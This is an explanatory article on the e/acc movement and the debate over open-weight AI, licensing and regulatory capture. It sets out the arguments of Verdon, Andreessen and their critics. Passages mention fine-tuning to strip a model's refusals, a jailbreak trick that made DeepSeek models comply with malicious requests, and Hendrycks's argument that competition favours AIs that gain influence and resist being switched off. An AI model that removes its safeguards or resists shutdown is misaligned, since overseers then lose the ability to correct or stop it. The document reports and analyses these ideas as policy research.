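# Effective accelerationism's case for open-weights and decentralised AI

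## Effective accelerationism, open weights and the call for AI licences

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a technology movement that began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Its supporters hold that technological progress, especially in AI, should go faster, and that competition will steer it better than governments or expert committees can. In AI policy, they want capable models to be as widely available as possible, and they oppose laws that would make developers seek official permission first. Safety critics, who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, dispute both positions. The dispute took its present form in 2023, when the head of OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing system and a group of investors, researchers and company founders opposed the idea.

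### The movement and Guillaume Verdon

According to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a set of rough notes on a live audio conversation in March 2023, the founders of effective accelerationism met in late-night online sessions with an audience of perhaps five to twenty. They bonded over mocking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members fear AI. A friend they called Zesty coined "effective acceleration" as a parody of it. In May 2022 a pseudonymous account, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in a post that Jezos later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

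A more serious statement followed on 10 July 2022, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a "physics-first" account of their beliefs. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and use it up. Jezos and bayeslord treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this process, and conclude that a society adapts best when many different ventures compete and nobody controls them from above. They warn against over-regulating technology but do not mention open models, which became part of the programme later, by the time of the March 2023 conversation.

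Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. In a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he had moved from theoretical physics, including black holes and cosmology, to quantum computing and then to quantum machine learning, which tries to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. Lonsdale introduces him in *Ep 76* as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. Verdon told Fridman that he had opened the anonymous account to try out ideas he was not comfortable putting his own name to. He then left the company, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run.

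Extropic, the company he later founded, is trying to build an AI chip that draws on the physics of heat and random fluctuation. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* puts its seed funding at about $14 million. *Forbes* first publicly connected the physicist, the company and the account in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of Verdon's voice, and argued that the public had an interest in knowing. Verdon confirmed the story but objected to it. He told Fridman that anonymity had let his community criticise the large AI companies and call out "how certain proposals might be useful for regulatory capture". His co-founder bayeslord stayed anonymous.

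It is uncertain how far Verdon speaks for anyone else. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds found a loose network without conferences or foundations, whose supporters saw no need to agree on every point. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised an e/acc gathering, told Dodds that builders of AI were carrying out the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Nick Davidov, an investor, dismissed the cosmology and thought the point was that progress produces the means to repair the damage it causes. The founders did not reject all safety work either. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling "reliability engineering" valuable and complaining about posts that claimed otherwise.

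### What a release of weights does

A large AI model is, in practice, a file of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text or images through the model and repeatedly adjusts each number to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

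A closed lab keeps the weights of its best models on its own servers and sells access to the models, so it can refuse a request, watch for abuse or cut a customer off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited this ability to monitor users when U.S. senators asked him about election misinformation in *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said OpenAI could spot a user who was generating misleading tweets in bulk, even if it would let a single one pass.

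A developer that releases open weights gives up this control. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines without being monitored. They can study its inner workings, or train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning) so that it handles a hospital's records or a language the developer neglected. They can also fine-tune it to remove the refusals that the developer trained in, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

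No one can recall a model's weights once they are public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a copy on BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but there was no central server to shut down. The accelerationists were delighted. In the diyhpl.us notes Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, calls the leak "amazing" and says that it is now impossible to lock the technology down. Safety critics see the same fact as the central problem, because a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a model after release can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the old one.

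Strictly defined, open-source AI requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code that trains and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that permit any use. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition. Meta has published their weights without the training data, and since Llama 2, in July 2023, its licence has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Verdon and most of his allies use "open source" for both open-weights models and models that meet the full definition. The imprecision matters little in arguments about legislation, which are nearly always about whether a developer may publish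 the weights.

### Licences, reports and the fear of capture

Altman made his request on 16 May 2023. Senator Lindsey Graham had pointed out that a federal commission must license a nuclear power plant before anyone can build it, and he asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. According to the U.S. Senate record, Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He agreed that a new agency should issue the licences and have the power to take them away. Licensing in this sense means that a developer may not train or release a model without prior permission.

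Altman wanted the licence requirement to apply only above a certain scale of capability, and OpenAI wrote a few days later that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant threshold without licences or audits. The established companies also disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, and said only that some tools should "potentially" need a licence. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the AI industry with no model to protect, supported the agency without reservation.

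Senator Richard Durbin called the hearing historic because he could not recall large corporations coming before Congress to plead for regulation. The accelerationists called it regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain, often by keeping out their competitors. American aviation is the textbook example. From 1938, an airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly scheduled routes between states. The economist George Stigler observed in 1971 that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline, or major long-distance carrier, since then. This protected the existing airlines from new competitors, and passengers paid higher fares as a result until Congress opened the market in 1978.

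The airline case involved a licence, which makes it a closer parallel to Altman's proposal than most examples of capture. The parallel is imperfect because OpenAI was asking for a rule that would have bound OpenAI first, while small developers stayed below the threshold. But a small developer that succeeded would eventually reach the threshold, and would then need the agency's permission just as it began to threaten the leaders. The exemption for small firms therefore weakens the charge of capture but does not refute it.

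Accelerationists had been expecting something like this. Two months before the hearing, according to the diyhpl.us account, bayeslord said that effective altruists had discussed licences for training models and controls on GPUs, and called this a massive risk. In the same conversation, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that Europe's data protection law had ended up strengthening large incumbents.

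The federal government adopted a milder measure. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government when they were training a very large model and give it the results of their safety tests. Companies that filed these reports could continue without a licence. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the general threshold.

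The order also told the Commerce Department to study the risks of widely available weights, which worried people who released models openly because such a study can lead to restrictions. In July 2024 the department recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That May, Altman gave Senate testimony that Fortune (2025) judged "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. He urged Congress to keep doing what had worked and avoid "a silly mistake".

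### The allies and their interests

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, adopted the label gradually. In the March 2023 conversation he said he was not sure that he was "a full effective accelerationist". He then gave his own view, which was based on economics and did not appeal to thermodynamics. He said that stagnation had been the great problem since the 1970s, and that slow growth had turned politics into a fight over fixed shares. Verdon told him he was exactly right. By September, The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) had noted the "e/acc" tag on Andreessen's profile. In October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Fortune (2023) called effective-accelerationist. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, the manifesto formalised a position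 already common among technology executives. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen posted simply "E/acc!" when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November.

Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also used the e/acc tag but gave it a gentler meaning. In a post that Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) reproduces with some amusement, Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat, called e/acc nonpartisan and put "technological optimism" at its core. His description gives no hint that the movement's founding notes refer to the will of the universe.

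Other allies supported the same policy without adopting the name or relying on Verdon's physics. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of the leading closed labs of lobbying for regulatory capture. He also signed the letter that Andreessen Horowitz sent to President Biden protesting the executive order. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, argued for openness before a House committee in June 2023.

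Nearly everyone on this side had money at stake, as did the closed labs. Verdon sells, or hopes to sell, AI hardware, and gains if more people run their own models. Hugging Face depends on others steadily releasing models. Ng runs a fund that starts companies, and Tan's firm invests in hundreds of startups. Many of these companies build on models they could not afford to train. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Masad's Replit, and in December 2023 it led a large funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. It had also bought shares in OpenAI that year, so it stood to profit from a closed lab's success as well. Still, venture firms make their money from new companies, which barriers to entry hurt most.

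Self-interest does not fully explain LeCun's and Ng's views. Both were publicly dismissing the fear of runaway AI years before Llama existed. Ng did so as early as 2015, when he compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Meta's own reasons were openly commercial, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in a July 2024 essay. Meta earns its money from advertising and does not sell access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. He expected outside developers to improve the model and make it cheaper to run. Above all, he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's platform again, as its apps depend on Apple's phones. These reasons apply to a company in Meta's position, and they would be much weaker if it had a model worth selling. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

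## The accelerationists' case for open and decentralised AI

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 that one of the biggest existential risks was AI power in very few hands, especially if a government shared it with the companies that control the flow of information. He said that history is full of people who did terrible things with too much power, whereas the fear of a murderous AI came from films like *The Terminator*. He would not give a probability of doom because he thought the future was too chaotic for anyone to calculate one, but he was confident that concentrated power was the more likely danger.

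If he is right, it makes sense to spread AI as widely as possible, and publishing the weights of good models is the most direct way to do it. Some of this reasoning comes from the July 2022 notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord, and Verdon applied it explicitly to open models in the Fridman interview.

### Variance

In their notes, Jezos and bayeslord borrow a theorem from the geneticist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. Fitness here means the number of offspring an organism leaves, and variance measures how widely that number differs among organisms.

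Take three equally common types that breed true and leave an average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 offspring. The mean fitness is 1.000. One generation later the types make up 30%, 33.3% and 36.7% of the population, because the third has outbred the others, and the mean has risen:

0.300 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 1.0 + 0.367 × 1.1 ≈ 1.0067

The gain of 0.0067 is the variance, (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, divided by the original mean. If the three types were identical, the variance would be zero and the mean would not rise. If the types differed twice as much, at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the gain would be four times as large.

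Jezos and bayeslord apply the theorem to companies, technologies and forms of government, which compete for money and people as organisms compete for food. Central control tends to make these things more alike, because a uniform system is easier to manage, and so it slows improvement. Over a long enough period, a freer society will overtake a controlled one.

The argument depends on nobody knowing the best option in advance. A planner who knew that the third type was best could adopt it everywhere and raise the mean to 1.1 at once, much faster than selection would. Jezos and bayeslord argue at length in the notes that planners cannot know this. They say that officials use simple models of a chaotic system, and that the information officials receive degrades as it passes up the hierarchy. They think even total surveillance would not help enough, because officials would still be limited to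 models that humans can understand.

Selection also reduces variance. In the example, the third type gradually replaces the others, and the mean can never pass 1.1 unless someone introduces a new type. Open models let more people do this, because anyone who has the weights can try changes that the developer never considered. Verdon described research to Fridman as a search that covers more ground with each extra searcher, and he wanted "every hacker out there, every grad student, every kid in their mom's basement" to take part.

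Verdon feared that even modest rules would drive some of these people away. He told Fridman that President Biden's executive order would make everybody register their GPUs with the government, and that the friction would put off hackers who might later make important discoveries, including in AI safety. This overstated the order, which required reports from companies working at a very large scale. His point about friction would apply to a rule that covered small developers.

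Verdon returned to variance in July 2026 in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. Hsu suggested that safety critics would welcome variety if someone could cut the small risk of a disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that nobody could do this, because breakthroughs also come from the unlikely extremes. Fisher's theorem does not support him here, since it describes how an average changes and does not address whether a rule could remove the worst outcomes and keep the best.

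### Fault tolerance

Jezos and bayeslord also object that control from above fails if someone corrupts the "root nodes", the few people or institutions on which everything below them depends. Verdon developed the point for Fridman with an analogy from quantum computing, his former field. A qubit (quantum bit) is so fragile that stray radiation can flip it. Engineers therefore use quantum error correction, which spreads the information across many qubits so that no single one holds it. When noise disturbs one qubit, the computer can detect the fault from its effect on the whole group and correct it.

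Verdon argued that people are unreliable components too, because they "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". His example was OpenAI, where weeks earlier, in November 2023, four of the six directors had dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the company came close to collapse before he returned five days later. Verdon blamed the directors' ideology, but his argument holds even if they had good reasons, because a handful of people could have destroyed the leading AI company, and others in their position might have sold it or handed it to a government.

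Some simple arithmetic, which is an illustration and not Verdon's own, shows how much decentralisation could help. Suppose that any controller has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt. A system with one controller then fails 10% of the time. A system with five independent controllers, which fails only when at least three are corrupt, fails much less often:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

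That is about 0.9%. The three terms give the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are corrupt.

The benefit shrinks if the controllers tend to fail together, for instance because they all depend on one investor. It disappears if each controller is corrupt too often. If each were corrupt 60% of the time, a majority of the five would be corrupt about 68% of the time, which is worse than having one controller. Verdon described a similar threshold in quantum computers, where error correction with poor qubits adds more errors than it removes. The calculation also covers only failures that involve a majority of the controllers, such as the capture of a whole industry. Safety critics worry more about what a single holder of a dangerous model could do alone.

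Open weights provide this kind of redundancy cheaply. If a closed lab fails, changes its terms or comes under someone else's control, its customers may lose the model they rely on. People who have downloaded an open model keep their copies whatever happens to its developer.

Verdon accepts some hierarchy. He told Fridman that the best error-correcting systems have layers that each deal with nearby faults, and that a good company works the same way, with programmers revising their code during the day and a manager checking on them once a week. By 2026 he thought a balance was important, and he told Manifold that he had once wanted pure decentralisation. Very little information reaches the top of a large system, so in his view the top should send few instructions back down. He gave the Federal Reserve as a model because it makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies.

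### A balance of power

Several controllers can check one another only if none is far stronger than the rest. Verdon therefore told Fridman that his priority was a "near equilibrium of capabilities", with open models "not too far behind" the leading companies. A leading company then has limited power over its customers, because they can switch to an open model that is almost as good and run it themselves.

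In the Manifold interview, he extended this to countries. He called a huge gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger, because a state or company with far better AI could predict its rivals well enough to control them. He also thought that if each great power had one supremely capable system, competition between those systems could lead to major wars. He called open source a great, though imperfect, way to spread AI power.

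All this assumes that a short lead stays short. If an AI could rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Verdon told Fridman that he did not expect such a takeoff. He said that an AI, however intelligent, has to learn about the physical world from experiments or from simulations that need a lot of computing power, which limits how fast it can gain control over matter. He also noted that new competitors kept appearing, including Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral.

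The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

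The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills.

| Period | Measure | Lag of open models | Source |
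|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
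| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The private benchmarks may be more reliable, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. None of the figures include unreleased models, so the true gap is probably wider. Even so, open models were less than a year behind on every measure, which is roughly what Verdon wanted.

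Verdon had imagined students and hobbyists keeping the race close, but a few well-funded firms contributed more. The leading open models in these comparisons, Kimi and GLM, came from Chinese companies, as did Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the closed Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

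Open weights are also of little use to people who cannot get chips to run them. Verdon told Fridman that Nvidia dominated AI chip design, that TSMC in Taiwan was the main manufacturer, and that the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Anyone who attacked, bought or took over one link in this chain could control the whole field.

His proposed answer is his own company, Extropic. He wants to end the field's dependence on one hardware design, and to fit more computing into less space and power so that people can run AI almost anywhere. In 2026 he spoke of getting 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. If Extropic achieved anything like that, far more people could afford to run capable models. But its computers still use silicon, and somebody has to manufacture them, so its success would weaken Nvidia's position more than TSMC's.

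### Markets and liability

Verdon told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it causes. Businesses would then avoid unreliable systems, so developers would have to make better ones to win customers. He compared this process to the domestication of wolves into dogs, and expected it to make AI safer more efficiently than "heavy-handed regulations" written by the established companies.

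Suppose a hospital adapts an open model to read X-rays. If it must compensate patients whose tumours the model misses, it has a reason to test the model thoroughly before using it, and its insurer has a reason to require those tests. A supplier that can show good results from an independent tester will win the contract. The patients get a safer system even though no agency has licensed the model.

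Placing liability on the deployer matters for open models because a developer that had to answer for everything strangers did with weights it no longer controlled would probably stop publishing them. A deployer such as a hospital knows what it wants the model to do and can check whether the model does it.

Fridman asked Verdon about four proposals from a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers who feared rapid progress. They wanted independent auditors to have access to AI labs, a third of AI research funding to go to safety, compulsory safety measures for models with dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harms. Verdon called the fixed share of funding arbitrary. He expected auditing firms to appear without a law because customers would want third-party proof, and he had already endorsed liability. On audits and liability, he disagreed with the safety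 critics mainly about whether the government needed to step in. He did not respond to the proposal about dangerous capabilities, where the disagreement is deeper because critics doubt that a lawsuit could remedy a catastrophe.

When Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and bad faith, Verdon said that this was why people needed free speech and the free flow of information. On Manifold, he gave another reason to prefer companies to governments, which was that governments adapt more slowly because a badly run government is much harder to replace than a badly run company, which goes out of business. He allowed that some regulation of AI might eventually be right, but said that none of the current proposals had the right scope and that it was best to have no regulation for now.

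### Capture and the separation of AI and state

Verdon also distrusts regulation because of who would shape it, and Andreessen is his best-known ally on this point. Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

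The essay uses an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists thought drinking was wrong and gave the laws a respectable public case. Bootleggers quietly profited from the laws because they sold more illegal alcohol when the legal shops were shut.

In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept out their competitors. He expected the bootleggers to get their way, because they understand the details of the rules and have the money to influence them. The result would be "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023), protected from start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen's precedent was the banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers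 wanted to end the danger from banks that were too big to fail, but those banks then grew even larger.

This explains how a harmful rule could win support from well-meaning people. It does not show that the Baptists are wrong about the danger. Andreessen argued separately that they are, saying that AI is a machine and has no wish to kill anyone. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he proposed that large companies should be free to build AI quickly but not "allowed to achieve regulatory capture", and that open-source AI should spread without barriers. He also wanted governments and companies to work together on AI's risks. But he wanted the West to dominate the technology, which is hard to reconcile with Verdon's hope that no country will.

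Verdon's slogan is "separation of AI and state". He told Fridman that the interests of the large AI companies and the government were beginning to coincide, and that together they could form a cartel with absolute power over everyone else. He thought some of the industry's leaders were good people, but worried that a centralised structure would become a target for anyone who wanted to take it over.

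Verdon called safety "the perfect cover for centralization of power", because a demand for safety has no natural limit. A system that is 99.99% safe could always be a little safer, and each improvement can justify more surveillance. He told Fridman that he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it, but he objected to its use as an argument for control.

By December 2024 Verdon was defending a stronger principle. Reason titled its interview with him "Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?", after the part of the US Constitution that protects the right to bear arms. Explaining the idea to Manifold in 2026, he said he would extend the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to what AI systems write, so that no central authority could decide what people are allowed to think. He argued that a right to own computing power would then stop the government from keeping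 AI for itself and using it to rule over everyone else. He did not expect every home to have a supercomputer, but he wanted the gap to be smaller and everyone to own and control a personal AI.

Ordinary equipment already makes this partly possible. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the best AI from a year or less before. But the comparison with guns creates a problem for Verdon, because it implies that AI is a source of power over other people, which is also why safety critics want to restrict it.

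In the Manifold interview, Hsu reasoned that nobody could control AI development while even one country, such as Singapore, continued it alone. Control would therefore require a world government with authority over every lab, and the people running that government could control the rest of humanity. Verdon agreed, and added that such power would attract the wrong people. Even if the founders meant well, others would learn to exploit their good intentions and eventually replace them.

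Verdon applied this to Anthropic. He considered its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person who might not notice dishonesty in others. Anthropic had recently clashed with the Trump administration and, in Verdon's words, "lost control of their own model". He said this would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had models of the same class. Verdon told Hsu that he broadly supported the administration and its AI policy, but in his example a government overrides a private developer, which a separation of AI and state would forbid.

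## The critics' case and the accelerationists' answers

### Harm that needs only one actor

Spreading control among five independent holders, each with a 10% chance of going bad, keeps the risk of a corrupt majority below 1%. It does not protect people from harm that one holder could do alone, such as starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. If each of the five has a 10% chance of misusing a capable model, the chance that at least one does is:

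1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

With a single holder it would be 10%. So on the same assumptions, spreading control helps against tyranny and hurts against catastrophe.

Anthropic's Amodei has argued that open models are harder to keep safe because the developer can no longer cut off a dangerous user, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he answers people who fear a catastrophe by asking them to trace the chain of events leading to it and put a probability on each link. Very often, he said, one of the links is physically impossible or highly unlikely.

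This is a fair demand, but the number of attempts matters too. Suppose a plot has four steps and an amateur has a 10% chance of managing each. A single attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but among a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If a model doubles the chance of managing each step, that figure rises to about 80%. These numbers are invented, and a thousand serious attempts may be far too many, but they illustrate that the disagreement depends on how many people would try and how much a model would help them.

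### Marginal risk

The most careful defence of open models on this point came from academics who don't use the e/acc label. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. If a search engine gives the same help, the model adds little risk.

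"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed that anyone claiming open models pose a risk should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence of added harm, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Most of the earlier studies it examined had skipped some of these steps. It concluded that research on cyberattacks and biological weapons was too thin to establish how much risk open models add. It did find considerable added harm from open image generators, which people were using to make fake sexual pictures of real people.

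That was a judgement about the evidence on models from 2023, and weak evidence of harm does not show that a model is safe. The method can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each of ten releases makes an attack 5% easier than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the attack ends up 63% easier.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, provides better evidence on biology. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models while attempting tasks in a real laboratory, modelled on the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance easily explains.

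The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have been anything from a mild hindrance to a large benefit. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few for the trial to detect a modest effect, and it did not test what trained biologists could do with the same help.

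The result still counts in favour of the open models of that period, which were no better than the ones in the trial. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Open models trail closed ones by months, so anyone can now download a more capable model than the novices used.

The official assessments of cybersecurity are less reassuring. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The test covered only one company's safeguards, and another open developer might do better. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute flagged the open model Kimi K3 for significant cyber capabilities, according to the trade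 publication Forkast.

A private cybersecurity firm went further, judging that the open model GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Fortune (2026) repeated this finding with a reservation. The finding is hard to reconcile with the six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity that Epoch AI listed in October.

Dangerous abilities need not favour attackers. A model that finds a flaw in a program also helps the program's owner fix it, and an industry letter supporting open weights argued in July 2026 that broad access helps defenders more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected this as a general rule. He gave biology as a counterexample, fearing that an attacker with a capable model could work quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. Software owners can often repair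 a flaw within days. The case for open release is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, even though the measured abilities of open models are more worrying in cybersecurity.

### Leads that widen

Verdon's balance of power depends on open models staying close behind the leading ones. He told Fridman that AI progress was "just one big exponential", because each success attracts more people, money and intelligence to the research. He did not believe in a "hyperbolic singularity", meaning growth that would reach infinity at a definite date.

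Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, accepts the first half of this reasoning but worries about the second. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. His worst case was that the first to find some "magic leap" would use it to find all the others before anyone could catch up.

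A small model, in which x is an AI developer's capability, shows the difference. Under exponential growth, dx/dt = 0.1x, every developer's capability grows at a rate of 10% of its current level per unit of time, so a leader at 1.0 and a follower at 0.8 keep a ratio of 1.25 forever.

Now suppose that better AI also speeds up research, so that the percentage growth rate itself rises with capability. The simplest version is dx/dt = 0.1x². At the start the leader grows at 10% and the follower at only 8%. A developer that starts at x₀ reaches x₀ / (1 − 0.1x₀t) at time t, which gives:

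| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 2.86 | 3.5 |

At time 10 the leader's figure becomes infinite, which is the hyperbolic singularity that Verdon ruled out. No real developer could follow the curve that far, because it would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, but the lead could become decisive well before then.

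Verdon expects the need for experiments and simulations to impose such limits early. The number of months by which open models trail closed ones cannot show whether he is right. In the table, the follower is always 2.5 units of time behind the leader, even as the ratio nearly triples. Under exponential growth the delay is also constant, at about 2.2 units. Both men would therefore expect a steady lag of four months, but their predictions differ on whether the leaders' progress keeps speeding up.

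The equations also leave out copying, a factor in Verdon's favour. In them, each developer's growth depends only on its own capability, but real followers also hire the leader's staff, read its papers and train on its models' outputs. Open release lets followers copy the most, but a company has less and less reason to release its models openly as its lead grows.

### Selection without human interests

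The accelerationists expect competition to improve AI as natural selection improves a population. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees that AI development resembles evolution but considers that resemblance dangerous. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he noted that selection needs only variation, some inheritance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development meets all three conditions, since developers build many systems, adapt the successful ones and drop the rest.

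Practices that spread through competition may not be good for people. Suppose two freight companies use the same AI to plan their routes. One has a manager approve every decision, while the other lets the AI act at once, delivers faster and takes the first company's customers. Its rivals then remove their managers too. Hendrycks expected this sort of pressure, among companies and among armies, to favour AIs that replace people, gain influence and resist being switched off. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the AIs hating anyone.

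Fisher's theorem, which Jezos and bayeslord use to argue for variety, gives no protection here, because fitness in the theorem means only success at leaving copies.

When Fridman put Hendrycks's argument to him, Verdon answered that people do the selecting, as they did when they turned wolves into dogs. He also doubted that AI alone would outcompete people working with AI, and thought humans would most likely augment themselves with it.

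The domestication analogy fits today's market fairly well, because customers do abandon models that ignore their instructions. But for thousands of years people controlled which wolves bred, and no dog ever became better than its owner at managing the breeding. Partnership between people and AI may not last either. For some years a good chess player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but the player now adds little or nothing. Verdon himself told Fridman that the world would converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". If survival depends on growth, people's usefulness protects them only while it contributes to growth.

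Hendrycks's objection applies to closed labs as much as to open models, because closed labs compete too. But open weights let many more people produce variants of a model, and make it impossible to withdraw a harmful model and its derivatives. A single controller could stop the competition, but would then hold the power that Verdon fears most. Neither man has a way to keep competition and also guarantee that it serves people, although Hendrycks at least treats this as a problem that needs solving.

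### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, as a solution in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". The "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. He illustrated the idea with a cartoon of a traveller chased by a bear. In the accelerationist version, a single road leads to a bright castle, so the traveller should just run. In Buterin's version, the road forks and one branch leads to a dark castle, so the traveller has to keep moving but also choose which way to go.

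He told 80,000 Hours that delay does real harm and that the benefits of technology had outweighed even the disasters of the twentieth century, so that Germany was a better place to live in 1955 than in 1930 despite the war. But he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, because AI might become a successor species instead of a tool. He took the fear of an inescapable world government just as seriously, which helps explain why both Andreessen and a well-known account devoted to AI risk shared his essay.

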